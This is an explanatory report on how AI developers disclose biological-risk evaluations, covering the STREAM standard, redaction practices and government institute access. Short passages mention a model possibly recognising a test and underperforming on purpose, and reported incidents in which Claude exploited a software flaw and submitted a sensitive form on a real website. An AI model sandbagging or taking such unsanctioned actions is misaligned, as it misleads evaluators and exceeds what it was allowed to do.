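McCaslin and colleagues did not want the standard to push companies into publishing dangerous details. A company may withhold a sensitive item without losing credit if it gives the item to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the published report. A company can also remove parts of example questions as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. In McCaslin and colleagues' own sample, notes that replace long passages give the approximate number of words removed. Anthropic's "some content redacted" notes would be more informative if they did the same.

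The standard covers only benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that every model answers in the same way. It does not properly cover red-teaming or trials with people, the tests Anthropic weighed most heavily for Mythos 5. It also grades only how well a company describes a test, so a company could earn full marks for clearly describing a worthless one.

The third limit is more debatable. Graders give credit only for what appears in the model report itself, even if readers could find the missing facts in what the benchmark's developers have published. Companies sometimes change a benchmark before using it, so the original paper may mislead readers who rely on it.

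### How the reports of spring 2025 did

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti) used the standard, which all three had helped write, to grade the documents for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these documents because they were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, and then all three authors discussed the grades and gave the companies a chance to object.

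The authors counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and for automated grading. Eight of the 23 were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. The authors highlighted three of these seven: no company gave example questions, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which it would have reached a different verdict.

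Security may be part of the reason companies leave out example questions, but Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published partly redacted questions in 2024. They suggest that companies may withhold details of elicitation because these could help attackers or competitors, and recommend letting an independent party check those details.

A detail missing from a system card can change what a reader concludes. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the newer model seemed no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the card, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but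 OpenAI could have warned readers about the format.

In the other case, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, readers told that Gemini is about as good as an expert would have a very different impression of the risk from readers told only that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

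Ho and Berg had looked at the same three model families in June, along with five other companies' models. They sorted the tests by type and counted a test as a benchmark only if it had closed questions and was marked automatically.

| Model | Biology tests, by Ho and Berg's count | Benchmarks among them | STREAM criteria at least partly met, from Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
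| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 (40%) | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The percentages come from very few tests, so the difference between 40% and 50% isn't meaningful. Google's report met the fewest criteria even though its tests were mostly benchmarks, whose content outsiders could usually look up. The two studies used different criteria and different editions of Google's report. Ho and Berg checked whether a reader could find out what a test measures, while Reed and colleagues looked for the explanation in the report itself.

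Ho and Berg found that, apart from the public benchmarks, most tests were described so thinly that they could do little more than take the companies' word for the results. They accepted that some secrecy protects the public but doubted that this explained every omission, because companies also left out harmless facts. For example, OpenAI did not state in the o3 card whether its red-teamers were experts.

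The tests that readers understood best were also becoming less informative. Two of the three most common public benchmarks were close to saturation: the best models already scored about as high as possible. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. As models improved, more of the evidence had to come from tests that outsiders could not examine.

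Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to activate the stronger safeguards for Opus 4. To justify precautions, a company needs to show only that it cannot rule out a danger, and thin evidence can be enough for that. When a company places a model below a threshold, it is asking readers to accept reassurance, so missing methods weaken a verdict such as "short of CB-2" more than a verdict of "CB-1".

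Both studies are now dated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced all three models several times, and the reports came out before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues warned that their sample might not be representative and had the impression that reporting was improving. Some of the 2026 cards support that impression. Anthropic's account of its RNA test and OpenAI's descriptions of the protocol and design tests for its biology model include several details of the kind STREAM recommends. The 2025 grades are most useful as a baseline for later reports.

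### Bio-Probe against the checklist

Bio-Probe, one of the new tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, shows how STREAM works in practice. A model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers choose which ideas to test.

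Turner quotes the short paragraph in which OpenAI introduces the test. That paragraph is enough to show the kinds of omissions the questions reveal, though a STREAM grader would read the whole card, which may contain some of the missing answers.

| Question based on STREAM | Answer in OpenAI's introductory paragraph |
|---|---|
| What ability does the test measure? | Predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support |
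| Which attacker or threat is it about? | None |
| What score would be worrying? | None, but OpenAI calls the test exploratory |
| What does a typical question look like? | A general description, but no example |
| How many questions are there? | 21 results, though one result could serve more than one hypothesis |
| What form do the answers take? | A probability |
| How does OpenAI score them? | None |
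| Where do the correct answers come from? | Real experiments, but not who judged whether a result supported a hypothesis |
| Which version of the model took the test, and with what elicitation? | None |
| How did the model do, and how sure is the result? | None |
| How well do human experts do? | None |

Some of these gaps would count little against OpenAI under STREAM. A company has to describe its threat models only once per document, and OpenAI's card has a separate section on biological and chemical threats. STREAM is also lenient about worrying scores when a company states plainly that a test is not central to its verdict, and the word "exploratory" comes close to such a statement.

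The scoring method matters more, because a probability is not simply right or wrong. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis, 0 if it did not), then averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Two hypothetical models could both favour the correct outcome on 15 of 21 hypotheses and still get different Brier scores. A model that always gives 55% to the outcome it favours would score 0.23. One that always gives 95% would score 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI counted only which outcome each model favoured, both would get the same score.

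The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. In a hypothetical example, a model that got 15 of 21 right, or 71%, would have a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 50% to 86%. The model could be anything from no better than a coin toss to a very good adviser. With four times as many questions and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to between 61% and 80%.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. It assumes that the 21 results are independent, but they come from seven academics, about three each. If one person's experiments are all easy to predict, or all hard, the test has fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence. The share of hypotheses that turned out to be true also matters, because scientists tend to test ideas they believe in. If 15 of the 21 had succeeded, a model that answered "yes" every time would also get 15 right. A reader therefore needs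 a comparison, such as that strategy's score or the predictions of other biologists.

OpenAI has a good reason for using so few results. It needs unpublished experiments, which the model cannot have memorized, and these are hard to collect. Because the test is so small, publishing one question would spoil about a twentieth of it. Once an academic publishes the result, though, OpenAI could release that question without this loss.

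### Tests and incidents that go unmentioned

When a test is missing from a document, the company may have skipped it or run it without reporting it. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information on whether Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biology risk. xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four such tests, but had not reported whether it used them.

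Readers can find some clues by comparing a company's successive documents. Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section of the o3 card was much shorter than those for OpenAI's previous releases. Similarly, the tests listed for Mythos 5.1 don't include a team uplift trial. Such clues justify asking the company for an explanation, but they don't show that it hid anything.

A company can remove doubt about a missing result by stating that it did not run the test. In its February risk report, Anthropic states that it did not repeat the weapons-planning trial for Opus 4.6 and gives the older figures for Opus 4 instead. It says it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, for which it still has to decide what level of safeguards to apply.

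In the same report, Anthropic discloses that it had given less priority to "offline monitoring", a safeguard in which slower but more powerful software looks for misuse after a conversation. In May 2025 the company had described this as part of its defences, but by February 2026 it had found the results too hard to act on. Anyone with only the older document would have overestimated how much the company relied on it.

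OpenAI has also disclosed a test but withheld the detailed findings, without using redaction marks. Two pandemic experts questioned GPT-6.2 Astra under strict security, and nobody outside the testing group received the details. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI explains that specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas, so it publishes only an overall verdict.

Outside testers can fill some of the gaps, though they leave things out too. The UK institute did not name the five language models whose results it published in May 2024. SecureBio was more open about GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested an early variant with the separate biology filters switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused one set of misuse questions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.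 A company could easily leave such an episode out of its own account, because it fixed the problem before any customer could encounter it. Readers do not have to rely on OpenAI here, because SecureBio has published the finding and a technical report on its methods.

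## Why are details withheld, and how good are the reasons?

A company might keep a detail of its biology tests out of a public document for any of five reasons: publishing it could help an attacker, spoil the test for later models, give away something commercially valuable, break a law or contract, or expose an individual. Each reason fits some kinds of detail much better than others. Most of them justify withholding a detail from the public, but not from every outsider.

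### What the companies' rules allow

Under section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts. It may also redact a report to protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or to remove information that somebody could exploit to cause harm. This list of reasons is open-ended, but it does not include keeping test questions out of training data. The wording is from version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

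Besides disclosing each redaction, Anthropic aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Section 3.5 applies these promises to risk reports but not to system cards, where Anthropic publishes most of its biology results. The section therefore allows the company to leave details out of a card without saying so.

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text on safety grounds if it expected the text to increase the risk of misuse. It removed commercially sensitive text only if publishing it would harm the company out of proportion to the public benefit. As worded, the safety criterion doesn't include the public benefit, and a company that never considers that benefit will tend to withhold too much.

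OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company redact or summarise what it publishes about results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Google's 2025 framework offers to share evaluation results with governments, subject to a similar condition about proprietary and sensitive information. Neither passage commits the company to marking each omission.

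### Details that would help an attacker

The safety argument for withholding a detail holds only if the detail would help somebody cause harm, that person could not easily get it elsewhere, and the harm avoided outweighs what readers lose. All three conditions are plausible for a transcript in which a model without safeguards correctly answers an expert's questions about a weapon, but much less plausible for the number of experts who took part.

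| Detail | Value to an attacker | Value to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answer keys | High, if the answers amount to instructions | Shows how hard the test is |
| Transcripts | High | Show why a model did well or badly |
| Failures at specific steps | High, because they show where to get human help | Show how close the model is to a threshold |
| Scores by topic | Moderate, because they show which answers to trust | Show whether a high average hides a weakness |
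| Computing budget | Slight | Shows how hard the testers tried |
| Number of questions or participants | Almost none | Shows how much chance could affect the result |
| Number of experts and their fields | Almost none | Shows whose judgement the verdict depends on |
| Confidence interval | Almost none | Shows whether the score is clearly on one side of a threshold |
| Who reviewed the result | Almost none | Shows whether anyone independent checked it |

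The case for publishing sample size is the clearest. As with Bio-Probe, readers need it to judge how much of a score could be luck, and an attacker learns nothing useful from it.

The companies' own disclosures also weaken the argument that such details are withheld for safety. For its RNA design task, Anthropic published the size of the human group, the number of attempts each model had and the time limit, but it did not publish the number of experts in its February trial on new biological methods. That number was probably safe to publish too if the others were.

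Developers leave out the same kind of detail when they write about harmless subjects. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, including ordinary tests of mathematics and programming. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Habit and the lack of a common format therefore probably explain many gaps in the biology reports too, which fits Ho and Berg's doubt that secrecy accounted for all of them.

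Transcripts are a harder case because they are useful to both attackers and readers. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, language models gave novices no clear advantage. One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reread the participants' transcripts on behalf of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

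The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If novices lacked only practical skill, improving the written advice would help them little. If bad advice was also a problem, newer models may help novices more, since Rodriguez and colleagues found their advice more accurate. Nobody could have distinguished the two explanations using only the final scores. Since Rodriguez and colleagues reported the errors in aggregate, a few trusted people can evidently read the sensitive material and publish what it implies.

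### Harmless details in combination

Defenders of secrecy can reply that individually harmless details may be useful when combined. *ReproBAIT* (2026), by Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, a study by UK AISI and SecureBio of whether AI agents can rebuild biological software, provides a small example. The researchers withheld the name of one program because it was commercially sensitive, and the date of the paper describing it because a reader might have identified the program from the date.

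In biology tests, the argument that details could help an attacker is strongest for scores broken down by topic. Suppose a model scores 60% on a hundred questions about five topics. That average would help an attacker little, but scores of 95% on one topic and 20% on another would show which of the model's answers to rely on. A company can therefore have a good reason to withhold the topic scores while publishing the average, the number of questions and the uncertainty.

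Without some limit, though, the argument would justify publishing nothing, since almost any fact might combine with another. A company that relies on it should be able to tell an independent reviewer, if not the public, which facts combine and what someone could learn from them.

A related reply is that naming a model's weak steps helps attackers, since someone who knows that a model fails at one step and is dependable at the others can hire a specialist for that step alone. The companies partly avoid this problem by describing weaknesses in general terms. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 missed how errors build up over a long project, but didn't describe a particular project. This gives attackers little help, but it also means readers can't judge whether the model fails at the steps that matter most.

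Some critics of the companies accept this kind of caution. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted one of Anthropic's claims about deliberately engineered misalignment, meaning bad behaviour trained into a model on purpose. He chose not to explain his doubt in detail in public.

### When the danger has passed

The safety argument for withholding details of a flaw weakens once the company has fixed it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

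Anthropic used a model to search the exchanges for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Publishing the gap while it was open could have sent attackers to the contractors' hiring pages. By August the information was of little use to attackers, and other developers could use it to check their own platforms for the same problem. The Next Web reports that helping them do so was part of Anthropic's purpose. A company could similarly review each of its redactions after a set period and restore any text that no longer describes an open weakness. Correct answers about weapons would stay redacted, because they remain dangerous however good the safeguards become.

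### Partial disclosure of biological tools

The ReproBAIT study bears on a more basic doubt about whether partial disclosure protects anything. Developers of biological software sometimes publish a paper about a program but keep some of its workings private. They may want to protect its commercial value or limit misuse, as UK AISI notes in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). If an AI agent can rebuild the program from the paper, withholding the code achieves less than its developers hoped.

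Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that the best agent, when given the paper, matched or beat the original program on the chosen measure for two of three programs. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex one. The result shows that withholding code protects some tools only weakly, though each measure covered only part of what a program does. Because the researchers supplied the training data, the result doesn't show how much protection withholding data would give.

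The comparison with test reports is loose. An agent can measure a program's function, so it can try a design, score it and try again, but someone guessing at a redacted sentence in a risk report has no score to check the guess against. The closest parallel is elicitation, because a person with access to a model can try different prompts and see which work. A company that hides its own prompts may therefore delay a determined attacker only briefly.

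### Keeping test questions out of training data

AI companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by remembering them. Good questions take experts a long time to write, so a company has reason to keep them private even when they contain nothing dangerous.

The worry is realistic, since questions can leak without anyone publishing them. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had ended up in the training data. The finding comes from a review of the report's part on misalignment, so the affected tests may not have been about biology. Still, it shows that a company needs good internal controls as well as secrecy.

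Leaked questions inflate a model's score. Suppose a model could answer 40% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter. It gets that quarter right, plus 40% of the rest, for a total of 55%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so memorisation by itself is more likely to cause false alarms than false reassurance.

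A leak could still hide a danger in two ways. First, it shrinks real differences between models. If one model can answer 40% of the questions, the next can answer 50%, and both have memorised the same quarter, the score rises by only 7.5 points instead of 10. Second, a leak may help a model recognise the test and behave differently during it, for example by answering badly on purpose.

This argument applies to questions, answers and any transcripts that quote them, but not to how many questions there were, who wrote them or how the company scored the answers. A company can also publish questions it has retired from the test, and if the test has several hundred questions, it can easily give up a few that are still in use.

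### Commercial value

The commercial argument holds only if a rival could use the detail, the company would lose something substantial, and that loss would outweigh the public benefit of disclosure. It is fairly strong for training methods and for elicitation techniques that took months to develop. It also applies to contractors such as Dyno, which could hardly keep using its RNA task if the sequences and their scores were public.

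A competitor gains almost nothing from knowing the uncertainty around a score or the number of biologists on a panel. Learning that another company's model failed at a kind of task might help it decide where to compete, but that is a weak reason to hide a safety finding.

Commercial secrecy also involves a conflict of interest, because a company benefits from hiding embarrassing results as well as trade secrets. Anthropic's policy allows it to protect "other confidential business information", a phrase broad enough to cover both. It seldom gave intellectual property as the reason for a cut in the appendices of its February report. But the company decides whether the public benefit is large enough, and readers of the public version cannot check that decision.

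### Laws and contracts

Anthropic's policy includes three kinds of legal obligation, which leave a company with different amounts of choice. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology and information abroad, and anything posted online is available abroad. National security restrictions can cover what a government tells a company in confidence. A company that publishes such material may commit an offence, so if the restriction applies, it is sufficient reason to withhold the detail, however useful that detail would be to readers.

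Contracts are different because the company helped to write them. If it promised a contractor or customer confidentiality, it should keep the promise, but it could have negotiated for the right to publish a summary. For example, the terms behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information from the review and allowed METR to tell readers whether it had done so.

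Legal limits are also the only grounds on which Anthropic's policy allows redactions to an outside reviewer's copy. For example, the company may withhold something if sharing it would endanger its right to treat the information as confidential. It expects such cases to be uncommon and says it would not redact the reviewer's copy merely because material is sensitive or might leak.

Anthropic therefore accepts danger, commercial value and privacy as reasons to show details to fewer people. The reviewer must also say whether any redactions matter to their disagreements with the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, supports this arrangement as a way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. Such an arrangement protects the public only when a review takes place, and a biology finding alone does not trigger one.

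### Privacy

The privacy argument is mostly sound. Experts who test models for weapons risk may face harassment, or approaches from people who want their knowledge, and readers rarely need their names. Privacy is a weaker reason to omit the number of experts, their fields or whether the company paid them.

Very small groups are an exception. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Colleagues could identify one of these specialists from a precise description of their field, employer and career. A company can avoid this by giving the number of experts and their general field, as OpenAI did for its two pandemic specialists.

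Companies also have to decide what to reveal about people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, refers to such groups by internal labels. WDBO (2026), an American radio station, reported that the cases include unnamed actors who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Readers can learn what kind of attempt took place without learning who made it. Using labels also protects investigations and avoids publicly accusing people on evidence that no court has examined.

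### Claude's objection to a redaction

For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model first acknowledged its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised it on three points.

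One of Claude's criticisms in its review was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, meaning how closely their behavior matches what their developers intend. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted.

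The incident concerned alignment, not biology, and Anthropic placed the review in the report's section on misalignment, so it is no evidence that the company has redacted too much about weapons. Claude is also a weak substitute for an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it, chose the question and controlled what it could read. The criticism is still informative, because Claude had seen the missing material and Anthropic gained nothing obvious by printing an objection to its own decision.

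Readers would otherwise have had little evidence to judge by. The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A marked redaction with a published objection beside it at least shows readers where an important omission is.

Anthropic has shown that it can report incidents publicly without giving every detail. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of incident in which Claude, for example, exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Readers still learned what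 the model did and how serious Anthropic thought it was.

A biology incident may be harder to describe safely in general terms, because revealing even the topic of a conversation can be dangerous. A company could still usually report when the incident happened, how staff found it, whether a safeguard stopped it and how many people were involved, without revealing the model's answers.

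## What do the US and UK institutes receive from the companies?

Several of the reasons for keeping details from the public apply less to government testers, who can keep secrets and don't sell rival products. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both institutes models before release, along with some internal documents and data about their safeguards. Google has given UK AISI early access to at least one Gemini model and has had an agreement with CAISI since May 2026. This doesn't show that either institute has read a company's full, unredacted assessment of biology risk.

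### The agreements

The British arrangement goes back to the Bletchley Park summit. In a 2024 statement carried by WiredGov, the chair of a House of Commons committee said the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that failed to submit them.

The government has not taken up that idea. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on its access because of "commercial and security sensitivities". In April, in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said UK AISI had tested over 30 models, about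 one a month since its launch.

The American agreements date from August 2024, when the US institute announced memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and usually aren't legally binding. The institute was to receive major new models before and after their release, and to work with the companies on ways of measuring and reducing risks. The announcement did not mention internal risk assessments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had added partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs".

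An agreement shows what a company is willing to share in general, but not what it handed over for a particular model. In Britain, an agreement does not guarantee even access to the model, because UK AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

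### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed account of what the company has shared. It covers about a year of work, including tests on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful requests and answers.

Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers need both ends of that range to measure what information the model can provide without safeguards and how much of it a determined user could still get with them in place. An institute that had only the protected model could not tell whether a poor answer was due to missing knowledge or a safeguard.

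Anthropic says it gave "trusted government red-teamers" documents that included details of how the safeguards were built, a record of known weaknesses, "safeguards reports", and the content rules with specific prohibited requests. It does not specify which institute got which document.

Anthropic also gave the testers direct access to classifier scores. An ordinary user can see only whether the classifier blocked a message. The score also shows how close the classifier came to a different decision, so testers learn much more from each attempt. These scores are the closest thing to underlying data that Anthropic lists, but they are data about the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't mention giving either institute the transcripts of its uplift trials, its experts' notes or the raw results of its capability tests.

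The post also does not mention biology. The testing still has a strong, if indirect, connection to it, because the classifiers on Opus 4 were part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic adopted mainly out of concern about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Government testers who probed those classifiers were almost certainly working on weapons misuse, but they may not have measured how much biology the model knew.

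The "safeguards reports" are the best evidence that a government may have read a fuller version of a published document. Anthropic published its ASL-3 deployment report in May 2025, a few months before this account, and described the unredacted version as internal. The institutes may have received that internal version, an earlier draft, the public text or something else, since "safeguards reports" could describe any of them.

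The largest gap in the public ASL-3 report is the missing threat models. In the 2025 account, Anthropic credits the institutes with identifying areas where it might need more evidence "to support our threat models". They could hardly have done that without knowing at least the outline of the models, though they may have learned it in a meeting without receiving the written analysis.

In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic promises to share the redacted text with "some external reviewers", who may or may not include government testers. Its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety commitments last updated in July 2026, names both institutes as outside testers of its models. The page separately lists the readers of its risk reports as the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and "independent external parties". If an institute regularly received the full report, Anthropic could naturally have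 mentioned it there. But it might have left this out for security reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence that the institutes don't get the reports.

Access to the models continued in June 2026. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of a House of Lords debate, a minister says UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release. Quartz reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the two models before launch. That total covers all testers and subjects, so readers cannot work out from it how much time either institute spent on biology.

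Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran Mythos 5 for cybersecurity testing with the cyber safeguards of the general-release models switched off. Anthropic has not said whether UK AISI had a version with the biology safeguards off as well. The biology parts of Anthropic's June and September cards mention no government tests, so the public knows that both governments tested Mythos 5 but not whether either tested it for biology risk.

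### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is much clearer about biology than Anthropic's account, because it names both the subject of the evaluations and the two institutes. It states that CAISI and UK AISI had early access to the model and evaluated its biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards.

UK AISI also received unpublished material about OpenAI's safeguards, including prototypes of the protections, the monitoring system's design, the biology content policy and the monitors' written reasoning. A monitor is a second model that reads a conversation and judges whether it breaks the rules. Its reasoning shows a tester why it let an answer through. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, from September 2025, dates the British work on biological safeguards to May of that year and describes it as continuing rather than tied to a single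 launch. The American work it describes was mainly about the security of ChatGPT agent.

These statements show that UK AISI had all three kinds of access in 2025: a model, documents and underlying data. But the documents and data concerned safeguards, as they did at Anthropic. An institute could have everything on OpenAI's list and still not know how OpenAI's own experts graded the model's answers or why the company rated the model below Critical.

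The published British work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about alignment and monitoring. SecureBio and the other known outside biology testers of GPT-6.2 are not government bodies, so their involvement doesn't show whether the US or UK institute also tested that model on biology. What OpenAI shared with UK AISI about GPT-5 doesn't prove that it shared the same things about a later model.

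### Google DeepMind

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given UK AISI early access. It named private firms among its other outside assessors, so a reference to "independent testing" in a Google report, including the Gemini 4 Argon report, does not prove that a government took part.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced a wider research partnership with UK AISI, under which it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. This is the most generously worded of the three companies' agreements. The research topics Google named were monitoring a model's written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. Google did not name biology, so its promise to share data doesn't establish that UK AISI receives its biology results.

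Neither the May 2026 agreement nor the conditional offer in Google's framework shows what CAISI, the US institute, received for Argon or Carbon.

The table lists the evidence by kind of access. "Stated" means the company or a government has said so, "implied" means it follows from an agreement or a related statement, and "unknown" means these statements are not enough to tell.

| Company and model | The model itself | Documents | Underlying data |
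|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Stated for both institutes, some versions without protection | Stated for safeguard designs, weaknesses and content rules; implied for threat models; unknown for the full ASL-3 report | Stated for classifier scores; unknown for capability results |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Stated for UK AISI and the US government | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Stated for both, including biology | Stated for UK AISI: monitor design and biology policy | Stated for UK AISI: monitors' reasoning; unknown for capability results |
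| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Stated for UK AISI; implied for CAISI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Stated for UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Gemini 4 | Implied for CAISI | Unknown | Unknown |

The record of what the institutes receive is fuller for 2025 than for 2026, although the models have become more capable and Anthropic, at least, now publishes much more about its own biology tests. The companies may be sharing as much as before but describing it less.

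### The Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI. The Financial Times broke the story about a week later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper reported that comparable American organisations did get access and that no major model had bypassed UK AISI in this way before. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that this was a first for Anthropic's models. That claim is safer because the British government doesn't publish a list of the models it receives.

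Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch post, the company described the model as available only to "a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI was still working closely with the industry, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that week. The Financial Times reported that British officials privately feared American companies were turning protectionist.

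The decision matters more for biology than for most subjects. Jones describes Mythos 5.1 as a model designed specifically for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Biologists can get it through a verification programme that Anthropic says it developed with the US government. UK AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day. But if Fable 5.1 blocks nearly all biology questions, as Fable 5 did at its launch, testing it would reveal little about how well the underlying model can answer them.

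Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, leaving out UK AISI reduces the total amount of government testing as well as the information Britain receives. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected similar episodes, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

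### Who decided, and what happened next

Early headlines attributed the decision to Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined" to submit the model. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

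Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House's stated reason for the request was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

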